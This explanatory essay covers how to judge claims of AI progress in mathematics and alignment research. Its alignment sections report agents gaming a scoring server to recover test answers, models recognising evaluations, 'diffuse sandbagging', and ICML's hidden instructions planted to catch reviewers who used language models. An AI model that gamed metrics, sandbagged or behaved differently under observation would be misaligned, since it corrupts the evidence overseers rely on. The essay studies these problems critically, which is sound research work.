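The number of failed attempts matters much less for a formal proof than for an experiment. An agent that runs a worthless method 4,000 times will get some impressive results by luck, but a proof that the kernel accepts is just as valid on the 4,000th attempt as on the first. For proofs without a formal check, failed attempts still matter. If the model failed on about 3,600 problems but wrote a convincing wrong proof for 1% of them, the release would include about 36 false results, roughly a tenth of the total.

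### Why the published percentages differ

Reports differ on how much of the release had formal proofs. Leech and colleagues give 42%, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* about a third, and Buzzard about 45%.

These figures don't all measure the same thing. Buzzard's is the share of the 722 papers that came with any Lean code, about 325 papers. Leech and colleagues count only complete proofs, and their figure seems to be a share of the 372 problems, which would be about 156 problems. Both can be right, since OpenAI wrote several papers about some of the problems. The figures also depend on when they were counted, because OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

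Buzzard also found that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but narrower result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw a "Lean" label beside the title could easily assume it did.

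Without those 38, there are 252 theorems whose code at least states the main result. That is about 35% of 722, close to Quanta's figure, though Quanta doesn't explain how it got it. A reader can trust at most that share without further work, because for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the remaining tests, though Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

A missing formal proof is not evidence that a result is false. At least half of the papers had no Lean code in November, and OpenAI withdrew only three. Rejecting every paper without code would discard far more true theorems than false ones. Screeners would do better to leave the claim open and ask for a formal proof, which AI systems can now often supply. Quanta reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and could do it in 30 hours by November.

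Formalization by AI can also be very unreliable. Meta claimed in a May paper to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta reported that the result was full of errors. But successful formalization can improve on the human literature. Axiom reported finding 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups.

Some mathematicians now wait for a Lean check before announcing a result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on fluid equations in September but held back a fourth because its Lean check had not finished.

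### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Some zeros, the negative even numbers, are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of ½. For more than a century, people have announced proofs that turned out to be wrong.

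On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. At 17 million lines of Lean, it was far too long for anyone to read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, using the four questions from Buzzard's post.

| What could have been wrong | What the communities did |
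|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Used the statement in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves a different statement | Two programs compared its theorem with a separate file containing only the statement |
| The proof is invalid | The official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

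The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland logged these checks on the first day. He records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC and that an independent checker accepted the whole proof at 19:05. Con-leche accepted it at 21:19, after running for just over three minutes on a large machine. The proof used only the three standard axioms.

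Two older checkers declined the proof because they did not support one of its features, and a third reached its time limit on five files but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. A screener who ran only one of the older checkers and treated any result other than acceptance as a failure would have judged a correct proof to be wrong.

The statement deserves particular trust because other people wrote it before the proof existed. It comes from *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). An agent that writes both the statement and the proof can adjust the statement until the proof works, but this proof had to match a statement that was already public.

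Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statement clause by clause. Without the clause that excludes the negative even numbers, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not ½. Another clause excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its zeta function has an artificial value of about −0.977 at 1. Loeffler's first version lacked this clause. If the artificial value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers, a risk that Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out.

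The release also proves the corresponding hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. It supplies its own statements for these, so they had to be read separately. The statements and axioms for all five theorems come to about 24 lines, which a specialist can read in an afternoon.

The calculation from earlier sections, applied here to invented figures, shows how a very specific check can overcome such a low prior when a single ordinary review cannot. Suppose that, before the release, only one in 10,000 claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis was true. A favorable AI review with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability to about 0.03%. If the full set of formal checks passes nearly every true claim but only one false claim in a million, its likelihood ratio is about a million, and passing it would raise the probability to about 99%.

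A specialist in November would have started with a probability above one in 10,000 anyway, because OpenAI's October release had included a formal proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This was the first result to rule out zeros in a strip of fixed width. According to Leech and colleagues, the number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

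### Why the old base rate would have misled a screener

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 problems on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. AI systems ranked the list, so it is only a rough guide to importance. Even so, a screener who assumed that famous problems are almost never solved would have been badly out of date.

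A screener needs to know what share of claimed solutions are true, which a count of solved problems does not directly show. Suppose 100 false solutions to famous problems appear every six months. If two true ones appear in the same period, a new claim has about a 2% chance of being true. If AI systems raise the number of true solutions to 30, the chance is about 23%. Now suppose the claim passes a check with a likelihood ratio of 18, as in the earlier examples. Its chance of being true rises to 26% under the old base rate and 84% under the new one, so a screener using the old rate would still think the claim was probably false.

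The number of false claims has probably also risen, because anyone can now ask a chatbot for a proof of a famous conjecture. The average claim may therefore be no more believable than before, while claims that come with a formal proof from a laboratory with a good record are much more believable. Separate base rates for these groups would be more useful than one rate for all AI mathematics.

Screeners can expect AI to produce general proofs as well as counterexamples, in which a single object disproves a general claim. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21%), and most of the results were general proofs.

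### When a solved problem was already solved

A formal proof doesn't show whether a theorem is new. Lean would accept a proof of Pythagoras's theorem just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Machine-learning agents also overstate the novelty of their methods, but mathematics often has a public list of open problems, and this can make a claim of novelty look better supported than it is.

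In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Every theorem in this episode was true, so checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake. Finding the forgotten solutions was still a real achievement, because it saves others from working on problems that have already been solved. A screener should have accepted the narrower claim that GPT-5 had located ten solutions in the literature.

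By January 2026, independent assessments of Erdős problems had found that AI models had made autonomous progress in some cases and identified earlier research in others, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems*. AI systems could therefore do more than find existing results, but each claim needs its own literature search to check whether the result is new.

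### The dispute over credit

A theorem can be new even if the main ideas in its proof are not. OpenAI ran into trouble over this in August 2026 when it published ten results from a model called Astra. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the original announcement, in which the company said there had been "no progress on the main result" of any of these problems for ten years or more (Willison, 2026).

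Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that several mathematicians disagreed. One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of very high dimension. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He accused the company of deliberately disregarding other people's work and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

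Another result settled a long-standing question by showing that not every group (a mathematical structure that describes symmetries, among other things) has a property called soficity. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and he blamed the publicity around it instead. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

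OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It planned small updates to the paper and changed the wording about a decade without progress. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had also argued that attribution should reflect how a result was produced, and that claiming human authorship of an AI proof would be a misrepresentation.

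That reply addresses correctness and authorship better than the complaint itself, which was about credit for earlier ideas. The 2016 and 2019 papers make the phrase "no progress" hard to defend, and the company was right to change it. The charge of deliberate misconduct is harder to assess. A model can reproduce an argument from its training data without any record of its source, and the people who prepare the manuscript may not recognize it. Readers who notice a missing citation can't tell from the paper whether anyone left it out on purpose.

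A screener could still accept both theorems as true and new while rejecting the claim that they came after a decade without progress.

For the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and published a procedure for correcting citations. It also said it would improve citations in future papers.

### How to search for earlier results

Someone searching for earlier results starts by restating the theorem in several ways, because an older paper may use different terms or prove something more general. They look for each version in mathematical databases, preprint servers and ordinary search engines. Then they find the paper that first posed the problem and look through later papers that cite it, since anyone who knowingly solved the problem would probably have cited that paper.

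The searcher should then do the same for the main steps of the proof. A search for only the headline theorem would have found nothing wrong with the sphere-packing result, because the estimate was new and the borrowed part was an argument inside the proof. Specialists are especially useful here because they often recognize arguments that a keyword search would miss.

Language models are good search assistants, as the Erdős episode showed, because they can match ideas expressed in different terms. But someone has to read each paper they suggest and compare its assumptions with those of the new theorem. If the older paper covers only a special case, a hasty searcher may dismiss the new theorem as already known.

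Searches fail most often when the earlier result is hard to recognize. It may be in an old journal that nobody has digitized, or in a language the searcher doesn't read. It may follow immediately from a theorem in another field whose author never thought about the problem. Specialists may also have known the result for years without writing it down.

For these reasons, a search that finds no earlier solution can't quite prove that a result is new. It is stronger evidence if the search method usually finds earlier solutions when they exist, which the searcher can measure by trying it on problems with known but obscure solutions. Suppose the method finds 80% of them, and that 30% of the supposedly new solutions to problems on some list had already been published. If a search finds nothing, the chance that a particular solution is old falls from 30% to about 8%. That is low enough to call the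 result "apparently new", but for a famous problem it would still be worth asking a few specialists.

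## Judging claims of progress in AI alignment

Alignment researchers can rarely check their results the way a mathematician can check a proof, by giving it to a program that verifies every step. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend, including when nobody is watching. A model that can book a flight has that capability, but it is misaligned if it secretly picks the airline that pays it a commission. Alignment research includes training methods that make models more honest, tests for harmful behavior, and ways for people to supervise models that know more than they do.

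### Four kinds of alignment claim

Different kinds of alignment claims need different checks. A paper may claim to improve a score on a stated measure, explain what happens inside a model, or prove a theorem, or it may claim that a model or method is safe. Many papers make more than one of these claims, so a screener should list each one separately.

The invented deception paper reports that its score on one test improved, falling from 20% to 2%. Anyone who has the model and the test can measure the score again. The claim is doubtful if the gain disappears on new questions, if the model gets its score by leaving answers blank, or if it becomes much worse at everything else. Even if the score passes these checks, it supports only a claim about what the test measures. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks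 (standard tests), it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model works internally by studying the numbers it computes as it runs. A researcher might claim that a certain pattern in these numbers means the model is about to lie. If so, the pattern should appear before lies the researcher hasn't yet examined, and suppressing it should make the model lie less. The explanation is wrong or incomplete if neither happens, or if the pattern is just as common before honest answers.

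Interpretability tools can have blind spots. The newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Fornasiere and colleagues built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed its own. Twenty more models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern. So if developers build an oracle from the model they want to inspect, its failure to report a problem is only weak evidence that the model has none.

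A theorem about alignment might state that an agent of a certain design will never resist being switched off. A counterexample or an error in the proof would count against the theorem, and a proof assistant can rule out errors in the proof. But the theorem applies to a real model only if the model satisfies its assumptions. If the proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what its users want, the theorem can be true without making any existing system safer.

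To claim that a model is safe is to claim that it will not do certain things. One clear case of the model doing any of them refutes the claim, and a gap in the supporting argument weakens it, but no number of harmless conversations can prove it.

Ding and colleagues rank the signals that can verify research, with formal proof at the top, followed by software tests and physical measurements, and with human judgment and a model's own opinion near the bottom. Theorems can be checked by formal proof, and scores can also have a fairly strong check. Safety claims usually depend partly on human judgment, even when the tests are rigorous, because someone has to decide whether the tests cover everything that matters.

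### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Safety claims are hard to check partly because the behavior they rule out may be very rare. Suppose testers give a model 3,000 tasks that might elicit deception, and it never deceives them. If its true rate of deception were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000.

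The general version is called the rule of three. After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is the rate p at which n clean trials would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the highest rate that the tests leave reasonably possible. The best estimate would be lower, at 1 in 3,002 with the uniform prior from the earlier audit example. But the upper limit matters for a model that millions of people use. If the model faced 10 million similar situations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 daily failures. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, and even that rate may be too high for a catastrophic action.

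The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and either assumption can fail. If the 3,000 tasks are 100 small variations on each of 30 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the testers really have 30 trials and an upper limit of about 1 in 10. The tasks may also differ from real use, in which some people deliberately search for prompts that make the model misbehave.

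The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If an AI judge (which may share blind spots with the model it grades) catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 1 in 500. The result applies only to the model as tested, because a new version, new instructions or access to new tools can change the failure rate.

### Models that recognize a test

The most awkward assumption is that the model behaves the same in a test as in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5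 and 32% for Opus 5.

These figures don't show that the models behaved better because they noticed the test. A model might also play along with a scenario it considers fictional, and so behave worse than it would in reality. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so outsiders can't tell how far to adjust their confidence.

If recognition made a random 43% of the 3,000 trials uninformative, 1,710 would remain and the upper limit would rise only to about 1 in 570. The problem is much worse if the model recognizes exactly the tests that concern dangerous behavior, because the clean trials might then provide almost no evidence about the failures people fear most.

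### Claims about models that don't exist yet

Many alignment breakthroughs matter mainly for future models, which nobody can test yet. Findings about language models, including alignment findings, often go out of date within a few years. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. These views are consistent because a method that works on today's models may fail on a model that is better at finding ways around it.

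Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, explains that researchers can't responsibly test a model on many "dangerous inputs", his term for situations in which an AI could actually succeed at going rogue. They have to study the model where it is safe to do so and then argue that its good behavior will carry over to those inputs. Convincing fake situations can help, but better models may also be better at spotting fakes.

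### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of an alignment claim with a stated measure. The researchers had a team of AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

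In the main experiment, a small language model looked at pairs of chat replies and guessed which reply people preferred. A larger model then trained on these guesses without seeing the right answers. The measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

Here the best accuracy is what the larger model achieves when it trains on the right answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher's 60%, and a PGR of 0.5 means it reaches 70%.

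Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. In the example with invented accuracies, the student would score about 65% with the researchers' best PGR and about 79% with the agents'. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000.

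The comparison with human researchers was limited. The two researchers put in about 112 hours in total, assuming eight-hour days, and they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the existing methods. The agents did better when people gave each one a different rough direction to explore than when all nine chose their own, so human guidance accounts for some of their success.

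### How the agents gamed the measure

Wen and colleagues had removed the right answers from the agents' computers, but the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and the server returned the PGR. The agents recovered some of the answers by changing the prediction for a single test example and checking whether the score went up or down. An agent did this for the five examples it was least sure about.

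Agents also tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. On a mathematics dataset, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. On a coding dataset, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also grouped the programs by which language model seemed to have written them, since some models wrote more correct code than others.

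None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and fixing the environment led the agents to find new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit. But they admit that unlimited submissions effectively turned the test set into a validation set (data used to choose between versions), so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Only a lot of luck or cheating could explain the whole difference from 0.23, however, and the next tests make that explanation less likely.

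### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to the mathematics and coding data, changing only the settings. The best method outperformed the human-tuned ones on both datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. The agents had developed both methods on chat data, so the tricks they found for mathematics and code can't easily explain the success.

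Wen and colleagues also tried one method in Anthropic's production training system, using Claude Sonnet 4. It estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example, corrects the labels accordingly and retrains the student. The best version improved the score by half a point, which could be noise. They suspect they did a poor job of extracting the strong model's own judgments, because they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

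The production test used a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, not the winning method, which had reached 0.97. The Decoder reported in its headline that Claude had beaten human researchers and that the results then "vanished in production". The first claim is fair if readers understand that there were two researchers and one main task. The second goes too far, because one unsuccessful attempt with a different method can't show that the winning method would fail in production.

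Wen and colleagues conclude that automating research is already practical when a program can grade the outcome. Their evidence supports that for small models and short experiments, if people watch for cheating. An accurate headline would be "AI agents beat two researchers at training a small model from a weaker one's labels, but one of their methods shows no clear gain in production". The evidence doesn't support "AI solves weak-to-strong supervision", let alone "AI solves alignment".

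### A better-protected follow-up

Chen, Wen and Kirchner closed several of these loopholes in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Each agent submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so it could not work out the answers one at a time. It had to write down its method before seeing any result, and another model checked the code for signs of cheating.

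For each problem, the agents tried to improve results on several benchmarks at once. A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, which discourages methods that exploit a single test. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

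For all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Because the researchers then used that benchmark to choose which method to test further, they needed another test that had played no part in the selection. They used Petri, which puts a model through open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison, and the gains on the hidden benchmark held up on models up to 4.7 times larger.

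The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers, covering seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150 scored ones. If all the methods were equally good, luck alone would put the best of 150 about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, compared with about one for the best of four, which is roughly the number of human ideas per problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

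The study gives good evidence that agents can reduce measurable faults in fairly small models. "Mitigate" in the title is accurate if it means "reduce". Saying that the trained models are safe would be a much stronger claim than saying that their scores improved.

### METR's review of a safety claim

In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues, among other things, that its own models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that a model's behavior may change suddenly with scale. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),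 the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

In October, the evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

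Outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. Since either finding could be reported truthfully without the other, a screener should record both. The narrower claim that these models posed little risk in July has some support, but the claim that Anthropic has shown them to be aligned does not.

A safety argument based on limited capability also gets weaker as models improve, and harder to support if their abilities become harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues reported. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on information from Anthropic.

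The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or block what they wrote. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their publication of such a critical judgment suggests that the review had some independence, although a veto can also discourage reviewers from writing criticism in the first place.

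METR had more access in November, when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

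Outside reviewers don't always endorse a report's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on judgments that nobody else can inspect. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so talk of "auditing" is premature.

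### Should people delegate alignment research to AI?

If AI agents can do alignment research, they might solve problems faster than people. Carlsmith gives automated alignment research an important role in his plan for making advanced AI safe. His earlier essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) relies partly on the idea that people can often evaluate work they could not have produced. For example, a researcher can test a training method they would never have thought of. Carlsmith is more optimistic about experimental work than about conceptual questions, where there may be no experiment to settle a disagreement.

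People who favor delegation can also test agents on questions whose answers are already known but not yet public, as Kirgis and colleagues did in two shadow evaluations. The original authors easily rejected the agents' papers. The AI reviewers the agents consulted never recommended acceptance either, and raised many of the same objections. In these two cases, finding the faults was easier than fixing them, for AI as well as for people.

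The opposing view is that plausible but wrong work is the main danger. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the most likely path to disaster is that people ask an AI system how to align a much more powerful one, receive an answer that looks right, and act on it. This could happen even if the AI isn't plotting against its developers. If the answer has a flaw that matters only in the more powerful system, experiments on existing models won't reveal it, and people may not get a chance to correct it later.

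Chen and colleagues accept part of this argument. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who warn that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets errors go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly to avoid this danger, so their results provide little evidence about whether agents can be trusted with the problems that worry Wentworth.

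A model could also do bad research on purpose. Anthropic's report considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms across many tasks. Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on this, because an honest agent can be just as wrong. The two problems also need different remedies, since monitoring an agent's reasoning might reveal sabotage but won't reveal a mistake that the agent sincerely believes.

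The weak-to-strong study provides evidence for both sides. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than proposing them would have, and they discovered several kinds of cheating. But they had not foreseen any of these, and they may have missed others. They also expect agents rewarded only for better scores to come up with ideas that are hard to verify.

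People disagree partly because they have different kinds of research in mind. The case for delegation is strong when someone can repeat the experiment on data the agent has never seen, but much weaker when the research is an argument that a future system will be safe. Tests with known answers help less there, because they only cover questions people have already answered. Careful reading may not make up for this, since *BMJ* reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors planted in a test of their reviewing.

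Researchers could measure how much easier it is to check alignment research than to produce it. They could give alignment experts a mixture of sound AI-written papers and papers with subtle planted errors, and record how many of each they accept and how long they take. If the experts judged experimental papers well but did no better than chance on conceptual arguments, it would make sense to delegate experimental work to AI systems and have humans do most of the conceptual work.

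### Questions for a claimed alignment breakthrough

1. Is the claim about a score, an explanation, a theorem or safety? METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models posed little risk, but they did not think Anthropic had ruled out misalignment.

2. Could the score improve without the behavior improving? The weak-to-strong agents recovered test answers from the scoring server and found shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data.

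3. How many methods did the researchers try, and did they keep one test out of the selection? Chen and colleagues compared the best of about 150 methods with a few human ideas, but they kept Petri for a final test.

4. What were the people in the human comparison allowed to do? In one study they tuned old methods for a week, and in the other they could not revise their ideas.

5. Did exactly the same method work on other data, larger models and real training? Anthropic tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 in production, not the one that reached 0.97.

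6. If a tool found nothing wrong inside the model, can it find problems that researchers have planted there? The activation oracles often missed the fixation of the model they were built from.

7. How many independent trials support the safety claim, and how closely do they resemble real use? Even 3,000 perfect trials leave room for a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000.

8. Did the model recognize the tests, and did that change what it did? Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 address the first question much better than the second.

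9. Would the argument still work for a more capable model? METR's agreement that risk was low depended mainly on what the models could not yet do.

10. Who outside the organization checked the claim, what did they see, and what could they publish? METR saw much more of Anthropic's evidence in November than in October, but it could not share most of what it found most informative.

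## Dividing scarce expert attention among many claims

Checking every claim thoroughly would take far more expert time than exists, and the shortage is getting worse. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris adds that the latest batch produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. The server has about 300 volunteer moderators, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). That makes about 135 papers per moderator in September 2026. Moderators only check that each paper suits its category and meets a minimum standard. They don't referee it, so the shortage of people who could test the results is much greater.

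### arXiv's monthly limit

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month across all subjects (闻乐, 2026). A rejected paper counts toward the limit because a moderator has still spent time on it, but a paper that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces it does not. Each paper counts only toward the limit of the person who uploads it, not those of the co-authors. arXiv makes no exceptions for conference deadlines.

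Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. arXiv had already stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review, and had begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Since May, authors who submit unchecked AI output have also risked a one-year ban. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv wants "incontrovertible evidence" before it imposes a ban, such as references to papers that don't exist. Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*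 (2026).

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the monthly limit ties the pace of science to the time moderators have. Someone whose agents run analyses overnight may get sound results in days and will reach the limit first. The limit also applies to everyone, although Dietterich blames a small group and submissions grew more than sixfold in arXiv's AI category while roughly doubling in others. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back. A paper mill, which produces fake papers for money, can avoid the limit by rotating the people who submit them. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do the same.

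Cutts is more sympathetic to limits on submissions. Publishing more papers is not the same as making progress, and people who can submit only a few may think harder about which ones are worth submitting.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the limit. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions might have grown faster without the limit, and one month is a short trial. But the total suggests that either most papers come from people who submit no more than two a month, or busier groups have divided the uploading among their members. The limit is also a very crude way to screen claims, because the number of papers someone has uploaded this month is weak evidence about whether the next one is true.

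### Rules at AI conferences

ICLR 2027, which took submissions in September 2026, limits how many papers each person can submit. No one may be an author of more than 20 papers, and each person may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer is someone who has already published at a major venue in the field. Under ICLR's author guidelines, the organizers will reject excess papers at random. Anyone with three or more papers must also review at least six, so people who submit many papers have to do some of the reviewing.

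ICLR's program chairs say that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers the previous year and none had more than 20 accepted. They admit that the rule for newcomers gives qualified reviewers a reason to add their names to papers they did not work on.

ICML 2026 instead protected its reviews by checking whether reviewers had misused language models. Its *LLM Policy* let authors choose between two sets of rules for their reviewers, and even the looser set barred reviewers from asking a model about a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organizers hid instructions in the papers that would make a language model insert telltale phrases into its review. Semafor reports that they caught about 2% of authors breaking the rules as reviewers, and the organizers rejected those authors' papers. This may deter careless reviewing, but a reviewer's misconduct is hardly evidence against that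 person's own research, so some of the rejected papers were probably sound.

### How sure is sure enough?

Screeners need a way to decide how likely a claim must be before they accept it, which here means acting on it as if it were true. The answer depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, G the gain from accepting it if it is true and L the loss from accepting it if it is false. Accepting is better than not accepting when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

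pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L/(L + G)

The threshold is 90% if L is nine times G, 50% if they are equal, and 20% if L is a quarter of G. In the last case, another laboratory can reasonably spend an afternoon on an idea that is probably wrong.

The same claim can have several thresholds because people use it for different things. Suppose the invented paper on deception has a 77% chance of being true, the figure Bayes' rule gave for a long-shot claim after two good independent checks. That is plenty for a researcher deciding which method to try next. A developer who would release a model to millions of people based on the result might need 90% or more, and should wait for a third check. If that check were as good as the first two and independent of them, passing it would raise the probability to about 98%.

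L and G should include the effects on everyone. Reviewers who count only the harm to themselves, mainly the embarrassment of passing a false claim, will set the threshold too high.

### Which check to run first

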